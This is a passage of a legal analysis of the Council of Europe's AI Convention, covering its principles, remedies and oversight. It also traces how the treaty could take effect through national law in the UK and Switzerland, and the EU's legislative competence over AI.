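Articles 7 to 13 list seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Their wording varies in strength. Governments must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" and accountability for adverse impacts. They must promote reliability only "as appropriate", and the treaty merely calls on them to enable supervised environments for testing new systems.

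The Explanatory Report makes some of the principles more concrete. It suggests that transparency could mean giving people a list of the factors a system considers, so a welfare claimant might learn that her changes of address and past debts counted against her. It adds that trade secrets, security and other people's rights may limit what she is told.

Article 10 refers governments to existing discrimination law, so it would not by itself settle whether the city may score claimants by country of birth. It also commits governments to measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", by which the drafters mean structural and historical inequalities. A government that took this commitment seriously might ask why a program with no birthplace data still flags far more people in one immigrant district.

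Stoyanova thinks these principles are mainly valuable because they could help courts interpret human rights. For example, the feasibility study held that people should in principle be able to refuse an AI decision that could significantly affect their lives. Neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report includes such a right, but she thinks the principle of autonomy could support one in some contexts. There is precedent for this in *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), where the Strasbourg court interpreted the ECHR partly in the light of treaty provisions that Turkey had not accepted. It is uncertain how much the court would take from principles as general as these.

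### Remedies and safeguards

The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 gave the "AI subject", the person affected by a system, the right to see the relevant records, to ask for a human to review the matter and to know when she was dealing with an AI system. In July 2023 the negotiators deleted the term and the rights.

Part of their content survives as duties on governments. Under Article 14, governments must make "accessible and effective remedies" available for human-rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. They must also take measures to:

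- ensure that someone documents any system that could significantly affect human rights, and gives the information to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
- make that information sufficient for people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself;
- let people complain to a competent authority.

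Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards wherever a system significantly affects people's enjoyment of their rights, and the drafters give human review as an example. Governments must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people know when they are talking to a machine, such as a chatbot on a government website.

Hohfeld's concept of a claim-right helps distinguish a right from a government duty. The Zero Draft would have given the welfare claimant a right to see the records. Under the final text, her government instead promises the other parties to the treaty that it will arrange for her to get information. If it doesn't, she has to rely on a right from another source, usually national law. Whether she can use the treaty under national law depends on how her country gives effect to treaties.

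The drafters leave each government to decide when a system meets the thresholds "significantly" and "substantially". A welfare program that suspends payments by itself clearly meets both. But if a caseworker sees the score alongside a dozen other facts, a government could decide that the score did not substantially inform her decision, and Article 14 would then not entitle the claimant to an explanation. Stoyanova objects that human-rights law normally requires remedies for minor interferences as well as serious ones. This criticism fits Article 15 better than Article 14, whose basic promise of remedies has no such threshold. Article 14's threshold on information may still do more harm, because people who never learn that a program scored them are unlikely to seek a remedy.

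The negotiators also dropped the provision that came closest to a rights-based law in the sense used here. The Zero Draft would have required a legal basis for any public-sector use of AI, and a careful study beforehand of whether the use was necessary and proportionate. Stoyanova reads this as assuming that public use of AI always interferes with human rights. That was too broad, since some uses, such as a spam filter at a tax office, interfere with hardly anyone's rights. The February 2023 draft had already largely met this objection by concentrating on systems that substantially inform official decisions, but the negotiators deleted that version too. Courts can still apply the same test under the ECHR when someone sues, but the negotiators removed the explicit duty to apply it before switching a system on.

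### Risk management and bans

Article 16 requires governments to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of a system's context and intended use and of how severe and probable the impacts are. They must include monitoring and documentation throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, testing before first use and consideration of the views of people whose rights may be affected. A government can assess the risks in its own legislation, by defining risk categories as the EU did, or require the organisations that build and use AI to assess them. The Council of Europe has developed a method for these assessments called HUDERIA.

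The drafters allow assessments to count "projected benefits for society as a whole". Ebers, who criticises the AI Act for leaving benefits out, would presumably approve. But a city could also use this passage to defend wrongful suspensions by pointing to the money it saves on fraud. Under Article 21, though, a claimant would keep any human-rights claim she already had.

Early drafts of the convention contained explicit risk levels. The Zero Draft had one level for "significant" risk and two for unacceptable risk. It would have banned systems at one of the unacceptable levels directly, and systems at the other, fully or partially, only if no other measure could reduce the risk. The negotiators removed the levels early on, and their reasons are not public because the talks were confidential.

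Article 16(4) is all that remains of the bans. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers no use incompatible therefore doesn't have to ban anything, and one that does may choose another appropriate measure. The drafters add that a government should consider a ban only for unacceptable risks, should check whether it could reduce those risks in another way, and should be able to lift the ban later. The AI Act's fixed list of prohibited practices is much stronger because it doesn't leave member states this choice.

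Stoyanova argues that the absence of risk levels does not make the treaty weaker overall. A provider can avoid the AI Act's high-risk tier through Article 6(3), while the treaty's general obligations cover every AI system within its scope. This is a fair point about coverage, but the treaty does not specify what a company has to test or record. The Act does, and in the EU the treaty will largely work through the Act, including its Article 6(3) exemption.

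### Oversight without a court

The treaty's follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, is made up of the parties' representatives. It can discuss problems, propose amendments, hold public hearings and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. It has no fixed timetable, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the member governments ask for a meeting. Each party must report on what it has done under the treaty within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or find some other peaceful way to settle the dispute. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

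National bodies handle day-to-day supervision. Under Article 26, each party must set up or designate at least one effective, independent and impartial oversight mechanism with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. An existing data-protection authority or equality body could serve as this mechanism. The Zero Draft had provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures might have led to bans, but the negotiators first removed the bans and then replaced "authorities" with the vaguer "mechanisms". The drafters accept oversight from within a government department if it is independent enough of the officials it checks. Stoyanova notes that they do not mention independence from companies, which could matter where industry helps to write the technical standards.

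No international body hears complaints from individuals under the AI Convention. A welfare claimant in a Council of Europe member state can go to the Strasbourg court once she has exhausted the national courts, but she would have to show a violation of the ECHR. She could cite a breach of the AI Convention in support, but that would not be enough on its own. People in Canada or Japan, which have signed the AI Convention but do not belong to the ECHR, have no access to that court.

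### Signatures and ratification

The treaty had 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Albania was the 21st to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the claim in a Council of Europe leaflet that all G7 members have signed relies on the EU's signature for France, Germany and Italy.

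The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the member governments in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No further ratification appears to have followed by early December.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more, at least three of them from member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of these ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The negotiators chose a loose framework partly to attract countries outside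 Europe. Five of those countries have signed, but none has ratified yet.

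## How does a treaty right reach a national court?

A country's constitution determines whether anyone can rely on a ratified treaty in its courts. If Japan and Canada both ratified the AI Convention, it would become part of Japanese law, but Canadian judges could not apply it until a legislature had passed a statute.

### Direct effect and incorporation

In "monist" countries such as Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified it and published the text. Dutch judges must disregard an act of parliament if it conflicts with a treaty clause that binds everyone. In "dualist" countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Norway, the legislature has to bring a treaty's terms into national law by statute, a step known as incorporation.

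The dualist rule protects parliaments' power to make law. British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, and Parliament has a small role. Ministers must normally lay the text before it for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. If ratification alone changed the law, ministers could legislate almost by themselves. Monist countries usually address this concern by having parliament approve important treaties before ratification.

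Even in a monist country, a court applies only the clauses that are "self-executing", meaning that a judge can apply them without further law. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Foster v Neilson* (1829). The English text of a treaty with Spain provided that Spanish land grants in Florida "shall be ratified and confirmed". The court read this as a promise that Congress would act, and declined to apply it. Four years later, in *United States v Percheman*, the court consulted the Spanish text, under which the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and held that the treaty protected landowners without an act of Congress.

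The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses a fairly typical test to decide whether courts can apply a treaty clause directly. The clause must be clear enough to decide an individual case, concern the rights or duties of individuals, and be addressed to the authorities that apply the law, not to the legislature. Some clauses of a treaty can pass while others fail. In 1997 the court directly applied Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which entitles children to a hearing in proceedings that affect them. Article 4 of the same convention, under which states undertake "all appropriate legislative, administrative, and other measures", would fail because it leaves the choice of measures to lawmakers.

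The AI Convention mostly resembles that Article 4, since its duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. A welfare claimant who relied on its article on remedies would be asking a judge to decide which authority hears her complaint and how much the city must tell her. *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, concludes that the treaty is not self-executing, meaning that it neither binds private parties directly nor gives anyone a private claim. These are separate points, since Swiss courts apply the ECHR directly even though it binds only the state. The claimant's opponent is a city, so her difficulty is that the treaty's clauses are vague, not that it doesn't bind companies.

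Her best argument would be Article 15, under which governments "shall ensure" procedural safeguards. This language is firmer, and it concerns individuals. But the safeguards are to be "in accordance with" the applicable international and national law, so a judge would still have to look elsewhere for their content.

The EU faces the same question, because the treaties it ratifies are part of EU law. The Court of Justice asks whether a clause contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any later measure. The EU's plan to implement the convention through the AI Act makes it even less likely that the court would let people rely on the treaty alone.

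A treaty can have some influence in court even if the legislature has not incorporated it into national law. British courts presume that Parliament did not intend to break the country's treaty obligations, so they choose the reading of an ambiguous statute that fits the treaty. This helps a claimant only if an ambiguous statute applies to her case.

### The Human Rights Act 1998

The UK's Human Rights Act is among the strongest examples of incorporation. The UK ratified the ECHR in 1951, but for almost fifty years British judges could not enforce it. In 1995 four people whom the armed forces had dismissed for being gay challenged the policy in the Court of Appeal. The judges could ask only whether the policy was irrational, and they ruled that it was not. The four had to go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where they won in 1999. Since the Human Rights Act came into force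 in October 2000, claimants have been able to argue in British courts that a policy violates their ECHR rights.

The UK's Human Rights Act 1998 copies most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights into a schedule, and its sections 3, 4 and 6 give courts different powers over officials and over legislation.

Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with these rights, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. A victim normally has a year to sue, and the court can overturn the decision and sometimes award damages. The welfare claimant could use this section to make the city justify its scoring.

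Section 3 requires courts to read statutes compatibly with the rights "so far as it is possible to do so", which can mean departing from what Parliament intended. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), a gay man wanted to take over his late partner's tenancy. The statute gave this right to someone who had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband". The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, read the phrase to include same-sex couples. If a statute let the city use "any information it holds" to check claims, a court could likewise read in a limit that excluded discriminatory uses.

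When no compatible reading is possible, section 4 lets the higher courts make a "declaration of incompatibility", but the statute remains in force and the declaration does not bind the parties to the case. In December 2004 the House of Lords declared that a law allowing the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with their rights. Most of the detainees stayed in custody until Parliament replaced the law three months later. Governments usually respond to a declaration, but they don't have to. A Scottish court made one in 2007 about the ban on prisoners voting, and the ban stayed largely unchanged for a decade. If a national parliament ordered cities to score claimants by country of birth, a British court could declare the law incompatible, while a Dutch court with a suitable treaty clause could refuse to apply it.

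The Act's other main limit is that section 6 covers a private body only when it carries out "functions of a public nature", which the courts have read narrowly. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), three of the five judges held that a company running a care home did not perform such functions for a resident whom the council had placed there. Parliament reversed the result for care homes but did not change the general wording. A company that only sells the city its scoring program is probably outside the Act, and it is unclear whether one that runs the fraud checks for the city is covered. The AI Convention expressly covers private actors working on a public authority's behalf, so the UK might need clearer wording to comply with it.

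Parliament could not simply repeat this method for the AI Convention. The ECHR prohibits officials from treating people in certain ways, so a court can test an official's decision against it. The AI Convention mostly requires governments to put measures in place, and a court could hardly judge whether a city council had itself "maintained measures" for the whole country. A useful statute would have to turn the treaty into duties for particular bodies and specify who can enforce them. Switzerland has begun that work, and a parliamentary committee has asked the British government to do the same.

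### Switzerland's choice

On 12 February 2025 Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the AI Convention and not to write a Swiss version of the AI Act. Minister Albert Rösti signed the treaty in Strasbourg six weeks later, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*.

The Federal Office of Justice's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a legal study the government had commissioned, found that existing Swiss law applies fully to AI and already covers part of what the treaty requires. It found gaps in the law on the transparency of AI systems, the assessment of their effects on fundamental rights, and oversight. Moving closer to the AI Act would have required far more legislation. The government also had economic reasons. *Swiss AI Regulation*, a bulletin from the law firm Homburger, reports that the government wanted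 to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning heavier burdens on Swiss companies than on their EU competitors.

In Switzerland, a monist country, judges can apply a ratified treaty directly only if it is self-executing. The convention isn't, so Switzerland needs new statutes almost as much as the UK does. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the draft act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Amendments are to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government plans to consult the public in spring 2027, some months after its original target of the end of 2026. Parliament must then vote, and opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days, so ratification is probably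 still some way off.

*Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), the Bundesamt für Justiz's preparatory papers for an October 2025 workshop, shows how officials compare a treaty clause with existing law. Swiss law already requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. The office concluded that this requirement does not satisfy Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, on risk management, because an AI system can cause harm without using personal data and because data-protection law does not directly cover some rights, such as protection from discrimination, especially against private companies.

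Enforcement of the existing duty is also weak. An organisation whose assessment shows a high remaining risk should consult the federal data-protection commissioner, but a private company can skip this if it has consulted its own data-protection adviser. Such consultations are therefore very rare in the private sector. There is no direct penalty for failing to carry out an assessment, but the commissioner can order one under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs. The commissioner can also order the company to suspend or stop its use of the data. Officials want a new assessment that is precise enough to prevent harm but not so burdensome that it discourages organisations from using it.

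The same papers discuss bans, which the convention leaves to each government. For public authorities, the office thought a statutory ban would be largely symbolic. The constitution already forbids any interference with fundamental rights that lacks a legal basis or violates the core of a right, and a later parliament could repeal the ban. This part of the constitution does not apply to companies, so only an explicit law could stop a private employer from using, say, emotion recognition.

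The office's reasoning about public authorities follows the rights-based model closely, but it underrates what a ban can do. Under a ban, a city's purchasing department knows in advance that it may not buy a system, whereas the constitutional rule may take effect only after someone has sued. Swiss courts must also apply federal statutes that conflict with the constitution. If a federal statute authorised a harmful system, a claimant would often do better to rely on a directly applicable treaty such as the ECHR, which Swiss courts generally place above federal statutes in human-rights cases.

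Alongside the draft act, Switzerland is preparing non-binding measures such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. In October 2026 the communications office presented a survey of what federal agencies are doing about AI in each sector, and a guide with template text for companies and associations writing their own codes of conduct. The convention permits such measures, but a person can enforce them only if a company writes them into a contract.

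Supporters of the sectoral approach can argue that a health or transport regulator knows its field better than a general AI authority would. But the approach risks leaving gaps between sectors and between levels of government. The Federal Office of Justice left cantonal and municipal law out of its legal study, although cantons and municipalities run most social assistance in Switzerland. A Swiss version of the city's welfare program could therefore depend heavily on rules the study did not examine.

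### The British debate over ratification

The UK signed the AI Convention the day it opened for signature in September 2024 but has not ratified it. British governments normally pass any legislation a treaty requires before ratifying it, so the delay partly reflects disagreement over whether existing law is enough to comply.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the convention into effect. He said it largely asks countries to comply with the human-rights regimes they already have, and he attributed the delay to the amount of work that such a broad treaty requires. Asked whether the government would extend the obligations to all private companies, he said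 this was "still an open question".

These answers are hard to reconcile. If the convention only restates existing duties, the UK should have little to do. The minister may have meant that officials still need to check every sector, which takes time even if they find no gaps. But he also told the committee that he had not seen a single analysis of gaps in AI regulation across the economy. His department had instead looked for gaps one harm at a time, and asked Parliament for powers to bring more chatbots under online-safety law.

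Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, said section 6 of the Human Rights Act leaves a gap because it binds only public authorities. Narayan replied that equality law applies to private employers. The remedies he listed were claims in contract and tort, complaints to the data-protection regulator, and the online-safety regime. He accepted that regulators' capacity was a concern, and worried that offenders might automate faster than the authorities policing them. He defended checking compliance mainly after release, saying AI was more like the internet than like medicines, which need approval before sale. The government's AI Security Institute examines some models before release, but only because companies cooperate.

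The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with the minister about existing law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), appeared on 14 September after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Members described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate regulators. They also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. In the welfare example, the city would carry most of the legal burden for a program whose design only the software company understands.

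The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations and reports that the committee wants the Bill to give "full effect" to the AI Convention. The main proposals combine both foundations:

- Parliament would prohibit uses that are incompatible with human rights, such as subliminal techniques and the inference of emotions, after a public consultation on the exact list. The committee would also ban very powerful AI that could escape human control.
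- Other systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
- Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk.
- Low-risk systems, such as shopping tools, would face lighter rules.
- A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish breaches.

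UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the proposals, says the human-rights committee asked for a "risk-based" law partly because it did not want to place unjustified burdens on business. There is also a good human-rights reason. Courts already protect rights after the event, but the committee complained that nobody could stop a dangerous system beforehand. Under its plan, a company's duties would depend on the level of risk, while rights would determine which practices are banned for everyone. The European data-protection authorities proposed a similar division for the GDPR in 2014.

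The division is less clear in the details. "Unacceptable risk" implies that some risk to human rights is acceptable, as it does in the AI Act, and the committee would leave much of the detail to codes of practice. It also wants to ban "inappropriate" profiling, which leaves unclear whether the welfare program would be banned. However, the committee goes further than the EU on approval. Under the AI Act, the company that makes the welfare program would check its own compliance, while the British proposal would require it to get permission first. Every high-risk system would then have to wait for the new regulator, so the proposal would depend heavily on the regulator's staff and expertise.

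Ministers have been more cautious. *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in August that the government might regulate if its voluntary safety arrangements with technology companies failed, while keeping a lighter approach than the EU's. The government had promised legislation in July 2024, but only for developers of the most powerful models. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

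The government had two months to answer the committee, but the deadline passed on 14 November without a reply. Three days later, ten campaigners and researchers, including the heads of Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), calls for an AI Bill with binding duties across the life of an AI system, bans on uses fundamentally incompatible with human rights, an independent regulator, ratification of the AI Convention, and no exemptions that would weaken protection. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed with no commitments. The government appears not to have replied by early December.

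The campaigners treat ratification as one item in the Bill, but ratifying the convention and passing the Bill do different things. Ministers could ratify without a new statute if they decided that existing law was sufficient. The UK would then owe reports and cooperation to the other parties, but a welfare claimant would gain no new legal claim. Parliament could also pass a strong AI Bill without the UK ratifying the convention. The Bill would help the claimant but not add to the number of ratifications. The demand for no exemptions would go beyond the convention, which lets governments leave out AI used to protect national security.

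### Do treaties change what governments do?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) is the most comprehensive study of treaty effects. It gathered 224 earlier studies and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis, which estimates an overall effect from many separate studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while treaties in other fields, including human rights, mostly did not.

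In the same study, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that appeared able to make human-rights, environmental and security treaties more effective. The AI Convention has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but in the EU the AI Act will supply fines and regulators for the duties it covers.

The finding needs some caution because governments choose whether to join treaties, so researchers have to guess what a country would have done without one. A government may ratify because it already respects the rights, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Monitors may also discover more abuses once a treaty gives them a reason to look, which makes it look less effective than it is. An average over many treaties can also hide differences between countries. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found that human-rights treaties had their clearest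 effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm autocracies, where people had a reason to use the treaty against their government and some chance of success. In her account, much of that effect comes through local campaigns and national courts, which makes incorporation important.

Researchers have studied incorporation most closely for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, because almost every country has ratified it and countries have given it very different legal status. Lundy, Kilkelly and colleagues (2012) compared twelve countries for UNICEF UK in *The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child: a study of legal implementation in 12 countries*. Interviewees in countries that had incorporated the convention thought that people there were more likely to see children as holders of rights. This is evidence about attitudes more than about children's lives, and countries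 that choose incorporation may already have taken children's rights more seriously.

Norway incorporated the convention in 2003 and gave it priority over conflicting statutes. In 2012 two families without residence permits argued before the Supreme Court that deporting them would violate the convention, because their children had spent most of their lives in Norway. A majority upheld the authorities' decisions, finding that they had given enough weight to the children's best interests. The convention required the court to examine that question but left the authorities considerable room in answering it.

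Sweden incorporated the same convention in 2020, although the Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that reviews draft laws, had advised against it because it considered many of the clauses too vague for courts to apply. Scotland followed in 2024, after the UK Supreme Court had ruled that parts of an earlier bill exceeded the Scottish Parliament's powers. The Swedish objection applies more strongly to the AI Convention, which has few clauses as definite as a child's right to a hearing. A statute that names the city, the software company and their duties would probably have more effect than a statute that copies the treaty's text into national law.

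## Who has the power to make these laws?

Before a legislature can choose between a rights-based and a risk-based law, it needs competence, the legal power to make that law. The EU may regulate goods and services for its single market but has no general power to legislate on human rights, which largely explains why its AI law resembles product-safety law. The Scottish Parliament, by contrast, can require schools and councils to respect a rights treaty but cannot set safety standards for the software they buy.

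### The EU's powers over AI

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in its founding treaties. In Opinion 2/94 (1996), the Court of Justice considered whether the European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, could join the ECHR, and found that no treaty article gave the Community a general power to make rules on human rights. The Charter became binding in 2009 without changing this, because its Article 51 rules out any new power for the EU. Lawmakers therefore cannot use the Charter as the legal basis for an EU law, although a court can use it to strike one down.

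The treaties do give the EU power to legislate on a few specific rights. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows EU laws against discrimination on grounds such as race, disability and age, but only if every government agrees. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection against discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond the workplace. Fifteen years later the governments had still not agreed. An AI law under Article 19 would also have needed every government's agreement, and could have dealt only with discrimination.

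The AI Act rests on two other articles of the TFEU. Article 114 lets the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Article 16 lets them make rules to protect personal data, and is the basis of the GDPR. According to the Act's recitals, its lawmakers needed Article 16 only for three kinds of police work: identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, categorising them by such data, and assessing how likely a person is to commit a crime. Everything else, including the duties that will apply to the welfare program, rests on Article 114. The split matters most in Denmark and Ireland, which have opt-outs from EU policing law, so the Act's limits on police use of live facial recognition do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

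*Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) calls it strategic to regulate AI through product-safety law, because product safety is one of the EU's best-established powers and already has working enforcement machinery. But the article warns that judges may have to weigh every right except privacy against trade and innovation, because the Court of Justice relies heavily on a law's legal basis and purpose when interpreting it. It bases this warning on *Laval* (2007), in which the court found that Swedish unions had unjustifiably restricted a Latvian company's freedom to provide services by blockading its building site to make it sign a collective agreement.

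The comparison with *Laval* is only partly convincing. The unions were restricting trade on their own initiative, and the court had to decide whether that was lawful. The lawmakers who passed the AI Act had already decided that certain restrictions were worthwhile, so a company can't escape a clear duty by pointing to the Act's market aims. Those aims are more likely to matter where the Act's wording is open to interpretation, as it is on "acceptable" residual risk.

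Article 114 also restricts national parliaments, because its purpose is a single set of rules. Under the Act's first recital, member states may not add restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. The Act allows stricter national laws on live facial recognition and laws that protect workers better. A national ban on all welfare scoring would be harder to defend, because a software company could argue that the Act already regulates such programs and so prevents a country from banning their sale. The government could reply that, under another recital, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws. A ban on use by the country's own welfare offices would be easier to defend than a ban on sales.

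### How far the single-market power reaches

The main limit on Article 114 comes from *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), in which Germany asked the Court of Justice to annul an EU ban on almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The EU had no power to harmonise health law as such, so its lawmakers had relied on the internal-market power, arguing that national advertising rules differed.

The court annulled the directive, holding that the power does not allow the EU to regulate the market in general. A law must genuinely aim to improve how the market works by removing likely obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. An abstract risk that differences between national laws will create obstacles is not enough. The directive failed because it banned advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays in cafés, where there was hardly any cross-border trade to protect, and because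 it didn't guarantee free movement for products that met its rules. A ban on advertisements in newspapers and magazines could have been valid because these cross borders. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower directive covering the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship, which the court upheld in 2006.

The court said that protecting health could still be a decisive reason for a valid internal-market law. The same reasoning applies to fundamental rights, so the AI Act's lawmakers may care as much about rights as about trade, provided that the law does help trade. The lawmakers argued that diverging national rules on AI would split the market. Few countries had such rules when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but the court allows the EU to prevent future obstacles to trade if they are likely. Software crosses borders easily, and the Act gives compliant systems access to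 the whole market.

The city's use of its program on its own residents has little to do with trade, but an earlier case supports the EU's power to regulate it. Austria required public bodies to report the names and salaries of highly paid staff for publication. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), the Court of Justice applied the EU's first data-protection law to this requirement, although no data had to leave Austria. It held that an internal-market law can cover some situations that have no link with free movement, because otherwise nobody could know in advance whether the law applied.

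A law can survive a challenge to the legislature's competence and still be struck down for violating rights. Ireland argued that the EU could not use its internal-market power to pass the Data Retention Directive because the directive was really about fighting crime. The court rejected this argument in 2009 because the directive regulated what telecoms companies had to store, not how the police used it. Five years later, the court struck down the directive on privacy grounds.

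### Hungary's challenge to the European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 EU regulation that protects journalists' sources and the independence of public broadcasters, also rests on Article 114. On 10 July 2024 Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul it. The notice of the action lists ten grounds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-486/24*, 2024).

Hungary argues that the Act's true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law through a free press, and that Article 114 gives no power to do this. It also makes the *Tobacco Advertising* argument that, even if the aim were a single media market, the Act does not identify the obstacles it removes, and differences between national rules are not enough by themselves to justify using Article 114. Hungary adds that the Act intrudes on national security, which EU law leaves to each state. It further argues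 that national or local authorities can regulate the field adequately, and that a directive would have left governments more room than a regulation does.

Hungary is not alone in questioning the legal basis. In *Grounding Media Freedom in the EU*, Longo discusses concerns that Article 114 is widening the EU's powers over media policy, while stressing the importance of protecting media freedom. But Liberties, a network of civil-liberties organisations, calls Hungary's position legally dubious and reports that no other member state has taken it up. Court rules prevent such groups from submitting their own arguments in the case, so Liberties published an unofficial brief.

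Hungary's case against the Media Freedom Act was pending when Liberties wrote its brief on 27 January 2026. Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) records that Péter Magyar's party won the election of 12 April, ending Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. The new government has since sought closer relations with the EU. Wahl covers events up to mid-August and mentions neither a judgment nor a withdrawal. In November the court closed two other Hungarian cases, about EU money for Ukraine's armed forces, at Hungary's request, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026). The media case could end the same way, but it appears to have still been open in early December. The Act applies in the meantime, because asking the court to annul a law does not suspend it.

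A broad judgment for Hungary would encourage people to attack the AI Act on the same grounds, since the AI Act also uses an internal-market power to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the AI Act is easier to defend because it governs products that companies sell across borders, it excludes national security, and its rules on police use of biometrics rest on Article 16. The parts most open to challenge would be duties on public authorities that have little to do with sales, such as the requirement that a city assess how its program affects rights. Governments can no longer ask the court to annul the 2024 Act directly, because they had only about two months to do so. A company or a public body could still dispute its validity in a national court, which would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice before refusing to apply the Act. If Hungary withdraws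 its case, the issue will remain unsettled for both laws.

In April 2026 the Court of Justice strengthened the place of rights in EU law without widening the EU's powers. It found that a Hungarian law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender identities to minors breached internal-market rules, the Charter and, for the first time in any case, the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, such as human dignity and equality. *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIEPS, stresses that only serious and systemic violations breach Article 2, and that the EU must defend its values within the powers it has. The judgment helps the court condemn a member state's law, but it would not help the EU pass a human-rights law on AI.

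### Why the EU has not joined the ECHR

Since 2009 the treaties have required the EU to join the ECHR. Negotiators agreed on a draft accession agreement in 2013, but in December 2014 the Court of Justice held in Opinion 2/13 that it was incompatible with the EU treaties. The court was concerned that the agreement would undermine its role as the final interpreter of EU law. Member states might have taken disputes about EU law to the European Court of Human Rights, and that court might have had to decide whether the EU or a member state was responsible for a violation, which depends on how EU law divides powers between them.

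Another objection was that the ECHR could require each EU country to check whether the others respect fundamental rights. Under the principle of mutual trust, EU countries normally have to presume that they do, for example when handing over a suspect under a European arrest warrant. The court also objected that Strasbourg would be able to review some foreign and security policy that the Court of Justice itself had no power to review.

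Critics thought the court was protecting its own authority at the expense of people with complaints against the EU, who would have gained an outside check on it. The best defence of the opinion is that 27 countries can share one body of law only if one court has final authority to interpret it. Negotiators agreed on most of a revised draft in March 2023, but the EU has still not joined the ECHR. Someone who objects to how an EU agency uses AI therefore cannot sue the EU in Strasbourg, but can sue a member state for its part in applying EU law. The Strasbourg court usually presumes that a state has respected the ECHR if EU law left it no choice. That presumption would not cover the welfare program, because EU law does not require a city to score its claimants.

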